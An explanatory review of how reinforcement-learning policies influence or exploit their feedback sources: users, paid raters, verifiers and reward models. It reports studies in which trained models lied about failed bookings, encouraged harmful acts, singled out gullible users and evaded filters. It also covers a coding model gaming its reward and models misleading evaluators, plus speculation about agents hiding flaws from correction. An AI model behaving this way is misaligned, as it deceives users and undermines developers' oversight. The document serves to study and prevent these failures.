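# Which feedback sources resist influence by the AI system they evaluate

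## What a feedback source does and how a trained system can influence it

Developers usually build a chatbot or a coding agent in two stages. In the first, a large neural network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, something rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rated behaviour more common. The rating stands in for what the developers wanted, so it matters a great deal where the rating comes from and whether the system can raise it by means other than good work.

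The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A feedback source is whatever scores those outputs, whether a person, a model, a program or an event in the world. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and produces one or more outputs, and the source scores each one. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training repeats these steps over many prompts without checking whether the scores are right.

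In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs or pick the better of two. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the ratings and use it to score outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, called an AI judge, scores each output. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this spares developers from engineering a separate scoring rule for every task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a verifier, a program that compares a final answer with a key or runs code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models are now trained with this method. Feedback can also come from events in the world. Silver and Sutton (2025) propose in *Welcome to the Era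 of Experience* that future agents be trained on signals such as a user's resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

Many current systems learn by a group-relative method. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one maths problem and the verifier accepts two. The accepted answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the group's mean is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts that mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the accepted answers about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. It then makes the accepted answers more likely and the others less likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the group's mean as the baseline removes the need for a second network to estimate how well an average answer would do. If all eight answers get the same reward, the policy learns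 nothing from them. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as the right one. Most problems with feedback start with such false positives, which are bad outputs that the source accepts as good.

### Four routes of influence

A trained system influences its feedback source when it changes the score by acting on the source rather than by doing the task better. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a system has something to gain from this only if it can cause the change and the change raises the reward it receives. A system can meet both conditions in four ways.

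The policy can persuade the evaluator. For example, a rater might doubt a figure in a summary, read a confident explanation of where the figure comes from, and mark the summary as accurate even though the figure is wrong. The policy doesn't have to plan this, because any wording that happens to convince raters earns more reward and training produces more of it. Persuasion here also includes cruder pressure. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, imagines an AI that has the goal of teaching its user Spanish and bribes or threatens whoever runs the exam.

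A trained system can also affect which cases get a score. A recommender system may drive some users away, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. If the people who dislike its suggestions leave, the average rating goes up even though the suggestions have not improved.

The policy can also alter the scoring machinery. A coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests can replace the tests with a line that always returns "true". Everitt and colleagues built a simple version of this problem in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area on a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the settings, but the agent can also change them itself by stepping on the squares that hold them. A standard agent gets the most reward by changing the settings to reward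 both objects and then collecting them all. Tampering with the inputs to the scoring rule also works. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI with the job of raising a user's step count attaches the step tracker to a paint shaker.

The slowest route is to change the evaluator, or the event that the source measures, over time. A forecasting system rewarded for accuracy can publish a forecast that causes the event it predicts. A recommender can change its users' tastes until they like what it offers. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) represent changing preferences with a family of reward functions rather than one, so the same person may rate the same outcome differently before and after the influence. They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system ought to aim for, and find that each either fails to rule out undesirable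 influence or makes the system impractically cautious. This makes the damage hard to measure, because the measurement needs a gold label, a trusted record of true quality that researchers hold back from training, and both the earlier and the later preferences could plausibly serve as that record.

Whether a policy learns to influence its feedback source depends on the learning algorithm as well as the source. Krueger and colleagues found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer learning process tunes an inner one, could make a system act on a previously dormant incentive to change its user population. By contrast, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that always plans as if its current reward settings will last. Under their assumptions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and in their grid example it ends up gathering diamonds.

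### Blind spots, and why some errors average out

A blind spot is a fixed error in a source that a policy can exploit without changing the source. Gupta and Joshi's examples include certain AI judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, and an answer checker that accepts any answer off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or larger. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction, using "tampering" only for influence on the reward process and not for "gaming" a reward function. The distinction is less clear for an AI judge whose parameters stay frozen. A phrase that fools the judge every time is a blind spot, but an argument that talks it out of a correct verdict on one answer looks much more like persuasion.

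The two failures look alike because in both, the training score rises while true quality stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. But they need different fixes. A blind spot doesn't change, so a developer who finds it with a gold label can patch it. Influence changes the source itself, so later feedback from that source may not reveal the problem.

Both failures differ from a high error rate. If a verifier accepts a random fifth of wrong answers, those answers have nothing in common, so the training updates they produce point in different directions and largely cancel. If it instead accepts a wrong answer only when it opens with a certain phrase, every update from an accepted wrong answer reinforces that phrase. The phrase then appears more often in the next batch, and the effect compounds.

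When a verifier's errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the answer is correct, the learning signal is scaled by J, which is 1 minus the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) describes J as a measure of how far the verifier beats guessing. A verifier that accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones has a J of 0.7, so the policy should learn in the right direction, but more slowly. The policy drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

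Experiments partly support this, though they also show that noise can still do harm. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, which the formula does not predict.

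Errors that the policy can steer can severely damage training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted verifier errors in simple arithmetic tasks. When the verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a clean verifier. They found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts such outcomes well. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) likewise found that two patches that removed the same number of verifier errors could lead to true accuracies as much as 38 points apart. The same paper describes two conflicting accounts in the literature, one in which training tolerates false positives and one in which it amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that the studies behind these accounts mostly tested different kinds of error, which seems right for most of the conflict.

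### Whether continuing feedback corrects a flawed target

Silver and Sutton assume that training targets will be somewhat wrong and expect correction to keep up with the errors. They propose that a neural network combine signals from the environment into a reward, with feedback from users continually adjusting the combination. They argue that an AI with the goal of making paperclips would not consume the Earth's resources, because people would show concern well before that and the reward would change in response. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they notice someone gaming the system, and they say that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

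In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose target includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, gains in one attribute eventually reduce another. In one example, a recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. A machine that optimizes only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four equal 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to 14.1, although the machine's own target has risen throughout. Experiments with reward models show a similar rise and fall. Under fairly general assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell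 prove that optimizing any fixed incomplete target eventually causes unlimited losses if the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

The result changes if the person inspects the world at short intervals and each time rewrites the target around the attributes that currently matter most. Every step can then be an improvement, provided the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the time people take to react. The person must also be able to tell what matters most at each point, which is difficult in an example where well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the machine must not hinder the updates.

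Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton challenges that last condition. If human feedback is part of the reward, the policy is optimized against it too, and the system can score higher by forcing people to give good feedback or by modifying them so that they show fewer signs of distress. Byrnes grants that the usual loop of training a system, looking at what it does and fixing the reward works now and will for a while. But Byrnes expects the loop to stop working once a system plans well enough to treat the coming fix as an obstacle and hide whatever would prompt it. Letting feedback choose among many possible rewards does not help if a capable agent could game every one of them. The evidence is thought experiments about agents that nobody had built when Byrnes wrote, so it is relevant to where the loop would fail but not to how soon.

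"Continuing feedback" may mean more scores from the same source or new information from another, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the difference is decisive even when the system is not scheming. A verifier could give identical scores in two situations, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training would then leave identical records, and no monitor that reads only those records could distinguish the two situations. No correction based on them could guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

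The score can rise even as the system gives fewer correct answers. If acceptance rises from 50 to 70 per cent while the wrong share of accepted answers grows from 10 to 40 per cent, reward rises by 20 points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45 to 42 per cent. In both the proof and a small experiment with a language model, auditing some accepted answers for true correctness makes this problem detectable. Developers, unlike this monitor, can also read the outputs and notice nonsense, but they are then acting as a second feedback source.

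The argument that feedback will correct a harmful policy requires a source that detects the harm while it is still reversible and whose verdict the policy has not influenced. Developers must also still be able to act on that verdict. The opposing argument requires that the policy can influence the source, that doing so increases its reward, and that the policy discovers this, either by chance in training or by reasoning. If the policy had no causal path to a source's verdict, the opposing argument would fail for that source, though the source could still miss some harms. Both arguments depend on the particular source, so the answer may differ between sources.

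Feedback sources can be compared on five properties: the routes of influence they leave open, their blind spots, their cost, their coverage and their latency. The last three determine whether a source that resists influence is practical to use. Cost is the price of a score. Yang and colleagues observe that direct human evaluation becomes more expensive as reasoning grows longer and interactions take more steps. Coverage is the share of the tasks we care about that a source can score. An answer checker can score a maths problem with a known solution but not a short story. Latency is the time between an output and its score. A short test suite may finish in seconds, but a new drug, as Silver and Sutton note, still needs trials that cannot be completed overnight. A policy can produce many more outputs before the trial results arrive.

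## Feedback from the people using the system

People who use a chatbot or a coding agent produce feedback, much of it unintentionally. Some press a thumbs-up or leave a heart on a reply. Many more do things the company can log and interpret, such as continuing the conversation, repeating a question in an annoyed tone, accepting a suggested line of code, deleting it an hour later, or coming back the next day. This feedback costs the company almost nothing to collect, and it comes from the people the product is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these people's priorities may differ from those of paid raters who follow a company's guidelines.

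### From a reaction to a reward

The simplest way to train on these signals is to treat them as labels. A developer collects conversations, marks the ones users liked as good examples and the ones they disliked as bad, and adjusts the policy towards the good ones. But users label few replies. At Meta, where Han and colleagues work, users of the company's chatbot leave a heart on about one message in a thousand.

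Their solution was a reward model, which can also score replies that no user has seen. They trained it to predict hearts, using a million replies from real conversations. Hearted replies were overrepresented, at a tenth of the set.

Return visits are harder to use, because a visit three days later follows a whole conversation and nobody knows which reply led to it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot run by the company Slingshot AI. After each of Ash's turns, the model predicts 39 things the user might do next, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight or returning within some number of days. A weighted sum of these predictions serves as the reward.

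A policy trained in this way can exploit two things, the users' judgement and the model that predicts it.

### Why users are the most exposed source

A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users are different, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Users describe their problems at length, and many chatbots store notes about them from earlier conversations, so the policy has enough information to treat one user differently from another.

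Users may also reward a reply for telling them what they want to hear, such as that one more drink is fine. Much of what users know when they rate a reply comes from the system they are rating. If an agent reports that it has booked a table, the user normally can't see whether the booking system returned an error. Users also give their rating within seconds, before they see consequences that may take days or years to appear.

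### What policies learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit these weaknesses during training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the model on both, and generated new conversations with the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. Their 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of use.

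In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence and gave high ratings to replies that supported giving in to it. The trained policy told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin was a great idea before a critic's visit. In the political setting, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views, and in one conversation it praised Stalin's use of force.

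In the booking setting, the policy tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the tool returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, so the policy learned to say that the booking had gone through, act as though it had not yet tried to book, or suggest that the trip might not be worth taking.

In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The policy learned to leave out the risks. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, and congratulated the patient afterwards.

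These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The four settings involve different mechanisms. A therapy user who already rewards permission has a blind spot that the policy finds. The false booking deceives the user, who can't see that the tool call failed. In the advice setting, the policy changes what the user does, which affects how the user later feels and what rating they give. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

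### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups because it would be unrealistic for everyone to reward bad advice in a therapy-like conversation. Users in one group rewarded harmful validation, and their stored profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Users in the other group rewarded sound advice, and their profiles suggested they were independent.

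Even when gullible users made up only 2 per cent of all users, the policy learned to recognize them and behave harmfully with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the researchers gave a trained policy two almost identical messages from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the policy offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the policy blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance.

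The policy could also tell users apart without such an obvious label. In follow-up tests where half the users rewarded harmful replies, it could use arbitrary traits, small differences in the opening message, or the user's second message, though the groups were sometimes harder to separate.

This selectivity makes the problem hard for outsiders to notice. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the policy trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. The tests did not include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. To find it, a tester would need conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

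The policy's written reasoning was not a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When the researchers let the policy reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the advice as good for the user.

### Why a second model made the manipulation subtler

An obvious fix is to have another model read each conversation and discard the bad ones before training. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the one being trained. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

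In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from claiming false success, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user had wondered about subtitles at a film festival. After an error, the policy replied that reading them could indeed be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. The reply contained no obvious lie and sounded considerate, so the filter let conversations like it through. The user never learned of the error and had no reason to complain. Training favored replies that satisfied the user and passed the filter, so it reinforced this kind of discouragement.

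In the therapy and political settings, the filter identified the harmful conversations and removed most of them, but the trained policy still produced harmful replies. It was trained only on borderline examples that the filter had classified as harmless. The harmful replies likely arose because the slightly more indulgent replies among these examples still received higher ratings, and the policy extended that pattern beyond anything in its training data.

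Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the policy's scores on the public tests, so a developer could become more confident in a policy that was still almost as harmful.

### How far the simulation carries over

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a model that finds and exploits vulnerable users if their feedback resembles the simulated feedback, but they can't show how often real feedback does. The researchers instructed language models to reward bad behaviour in certain circumstances, and described the advice setting, where the harmful choice always turns out pleasantly, as unrealistic. Another model judged how harmful the replies were. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones, of up to ten, was too unstable to produce more harm,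 so the study provides little evidence about influence that builds up over months. The researchers did not train on real users, which would have been expensive and, with vulnerable people, ethically doubtful.

They argue in defence that the result needs only a small minority of users to give such feedback. Real conversations offer some support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the chatbot validated what the user already believed. Conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The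 thumbs-up rate was below the baseline when users had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it.

One in 300 is well below the 2 per cent in the simulation, and a vulnerable user won't necessarily reward bad advice. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have over 300,000 such conversations daily, so training could include many examples of even a rare type of user. The Claude.ai data suggest that a developer who trained on those thumbs-up would be rewarding the validation, though they do not show that training caused it.

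### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real reactions and tested it on real users. They combined their model for predicting heart reactions with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
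|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28 per cent increase means about 280 more of them per million messages. The policy got them by adopting a more cheerful tone and saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

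Hearts had looked like a good signal beforehand. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The reward model's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which was trained directly for hearts. But a signal that tracks quality well among policies not trained to raise it can still be exploited by a new policy. This signal did not distinguish well between factual and non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

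Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in a later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel*, which covered 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They connected this to the sycophancy for which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. They judged models that predict user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They based their main reward on trained annotators' preferences, and used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat only to help choose examples for another stage of training.

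Real users helped Nie and colleagues catch a failure. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred the replies of the twelfth version of their system 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure. When the team released that version to a random group of users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent, which revealed that the version had exploited the reward model. Because the live test measured attention, it could not have detected a version that held users' attention in a way that was bad for them.

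### Cursor's live training on code

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and its users have a more practical test because they need the code to work. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. The company then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because feedback on an old version is less informative about the current one, and training on outdated feedback makes over-optimization more likely.

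In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor reported these figures about its own product and gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. The training system originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the bad score. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

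In the other hack, Composer began to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The rate of edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

In both examples the policy had affected which cases got a score, so it did not need to fool anyone about the quality of its code. Holding back can also be useful. Cursor reported that after live training, an earlier model that suggests code while the user types made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost the same as before, so the model had mainly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. The acceptance rate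 alone does not show whether a model is leaving out unwanted suggestions or avoiding difficult work.

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a policy more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a mistake. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. Hacking a simulated task just raises the policy's score, whereas real users with work to do are "less forgiving", and each attempted hack becomes a bug report.

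The company's own examples only partly support this. Users' reactions to the broken tool calls could not correct the policy, because the system was discarding those cases. A chart of editing rates alerted the engineers to the problem with the clarifying questions. Real use helpfully exposed the failures to people who were looking at other measurements, but the reward signal did not correct itself. The company also says that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is correct, but the dispute is about whether the reward does capture what users want. The claim is most convincing for failures that get in a user's way, such as an agent that won't edit. It is much weaker for the false booking, because the user is pleased with the result until the day of the trip.

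### Which user signals are harder to sway

Users' immediate approval is the easiest signal to sway, because the policy's own words may be the only evidence they have. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference later evidence makes. They trained two shopping assistants with a language model playing the customer. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people used the assistants to look for products that met a particular requirement.

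Immediately afterwards, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first assistant and 23 per cent for the second. In one test, an assistant trained the first way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

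Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on the user's prediction of what will happen, and the assistant can distort that prediction. Basing the rating on the actual outcome prevents this, provided the assistant's words have not affected how the outcome is presented.

A dissatisfied follow-up is only slightly harder for the system to influence than a thumbs-up, since a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain. Users have time to find out more before they return, but a policy can also bring them back by being agreeable. Zhu and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations by picking, at each turn, the candidate reply that scored best on a chosen signal. A separate model then predicted whether the user would come back. Choosing replies only for user agreement achieved 95 per cent of the improvement from their full mixture of signals. Choosing only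 for predicted return visits achieved less than half, because the candidates barely differed on that prediction.

Policies optimized for agreement and appreciation also drew shorter messages from users, with fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. They trained the version they released on the full mixture, and report that it improved retention in a live test of their own product.

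Waiting to collect feedback therefore helps only if the user learns something in the meantime from a source other than the AI system. A transplant patient who skips a dose on the system's advice and feels well the next day would still approve of the advice. Most of the Claude.ai users who had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it went on believing it.

Whether users keep the work is the hardest of these signals for the policy to influence, because users have usually run the code by then, and a failure can show up however the policy described the work. But a security flaw can go unnoticed in code that everyone keeps, and a policy can raise its average by attempting only safe edits. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and they expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That should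 hold when users test the result themselves. If they rely on the agent's own tests and summary, most of their evidence will again come from the policy.

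## Paid raters who do not use the system

Developers can avoid some of these problems by paying people to judge replies to someone else's requests. These raters aren't using the replies to plan their own trips or excuse their own bad habits. Companies still rely on this work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, rate the replies and write critiques of them.

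### From comparisons to a reward model

Raters work from written guidelines. Cox saw internal documents that show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. In the most common format, a rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that researchers still use, by asking crowdworkers to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.

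Developers check the ratings by having a second person judge some of the same pairs. Agreement is often modest. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, when random guessing would give 50 per cent.

The developer then trains a reward model on the choices. The model gives each reply a score, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

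P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the first output leads by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it leads by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developer usually then freezes the reward model and uses it to score the policy's outputs, so no person reads most of the outputs that shape the policy.

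### What independence changes

Using paid raters who are not users removes three ways the policy can influence feedback. These raters have no continuing relationship with the system, so the policy can't build up their trust or dependence over months. They also have no personal stake in being told, for example, that one more drink is fine. And the company decides who rates what, so the policy can't raise its average rating by driving away the people who dislike it.

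Research on sycophancy gives some idea of how much the personal stake matters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described the replies in HH-RLHF by 23 features and estimated how each affected raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful ones.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for replies that agree with the user is weak and uneven. They used an AI judge to score how much each reply agreed with the user. Preferred replies were more agreeable than rejected ones in 35.5 per cent of HH-RLHF comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two replies, and 1.5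 points in Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

The preference for agreement differed most between datasets when the user had made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim. Arena voters, who were judging replies to their own prompts, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were playing the part of the user, favoured it by 3.4 points, and Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. When more was at stake for the user, the overall preference for agreement grew in the Arena and shrank in HH-RLHF. One would expect this pattern if a personal stake makes people reward agreement. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast to the whole rating protocol.

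Even a slight bias in raters' comparisons matters, because training can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which such a bias skews the reward model and then shifts the policy's behaviour.

Independent raters can still be misled by a wrong answer that sounds right, because they may lack the time or skill to check it. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the working conditions of US data workers. People who can't check an answer have to judge it by signs of competence, such as confidence, detail and quotations, which a language model can easily produce. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did, though the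 advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed.

### Whether training teaches a policy to fool raters

The main evidence that it does comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without being told which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The story was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had access to the story and three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned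 more money for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy in two ways, once with a reward model learned from human judgements of answers to similar questions and once with a reward model learned from general Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

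| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. The paper's abstract gives the rise in false positives as 24.1 per cent for reading and 18.3 per cent for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60 per cent more often in both cases.

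The trained reading policy invented evidence or quoted selectively. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors that people usually look for. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose and the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, so how far the finding applies in practice depends largely on whether those rewards resembled the ones developers use.

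In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and concluded that it does not show deception arising from ordinary training with paid raters. They accept that training on human approval can reward deception, and Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users by Williams and colleagues.

The code gave the reading policy only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these excerpts, and it judged that about 86 to 88 per cent of them didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing. When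 the critics reran the original code, the policy learned to pick the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The code for the programming task also cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases.

They then repaired the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which required switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy now increased along with the reward and rose above 70 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

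A further run used the new model and prompts but again withheld the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain most of the failure to learn, while the fall in accuracy depended on the older model, the older prompts or both.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had built the flaws into the rewards on purpose. They said that real raters have too little time to check a long source, and that a reward model that couldn't see the story was meant to imitate them. They also said they had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They added that training software commonly truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins. The critics objected that the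 paper never mentions these design choices.

The defence is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the study had the story and a few minutes to search it, but the reward model stood in for a rater who did not have it. A developer training a system to answer questions about documents would treat the missing source as a bug.

But the critics did not repeat the human study, so it is still true that people given three minutes accepted more wrong answers from these trained policies. The critics also did not test the programming task or the other reading reward. Their rerun shows that training on a reward learned from human preferences can improve accuracy when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Raters lack that information when a task is beyond their skill or takes more time than they have, and in those cases the original experiment is a better guide.

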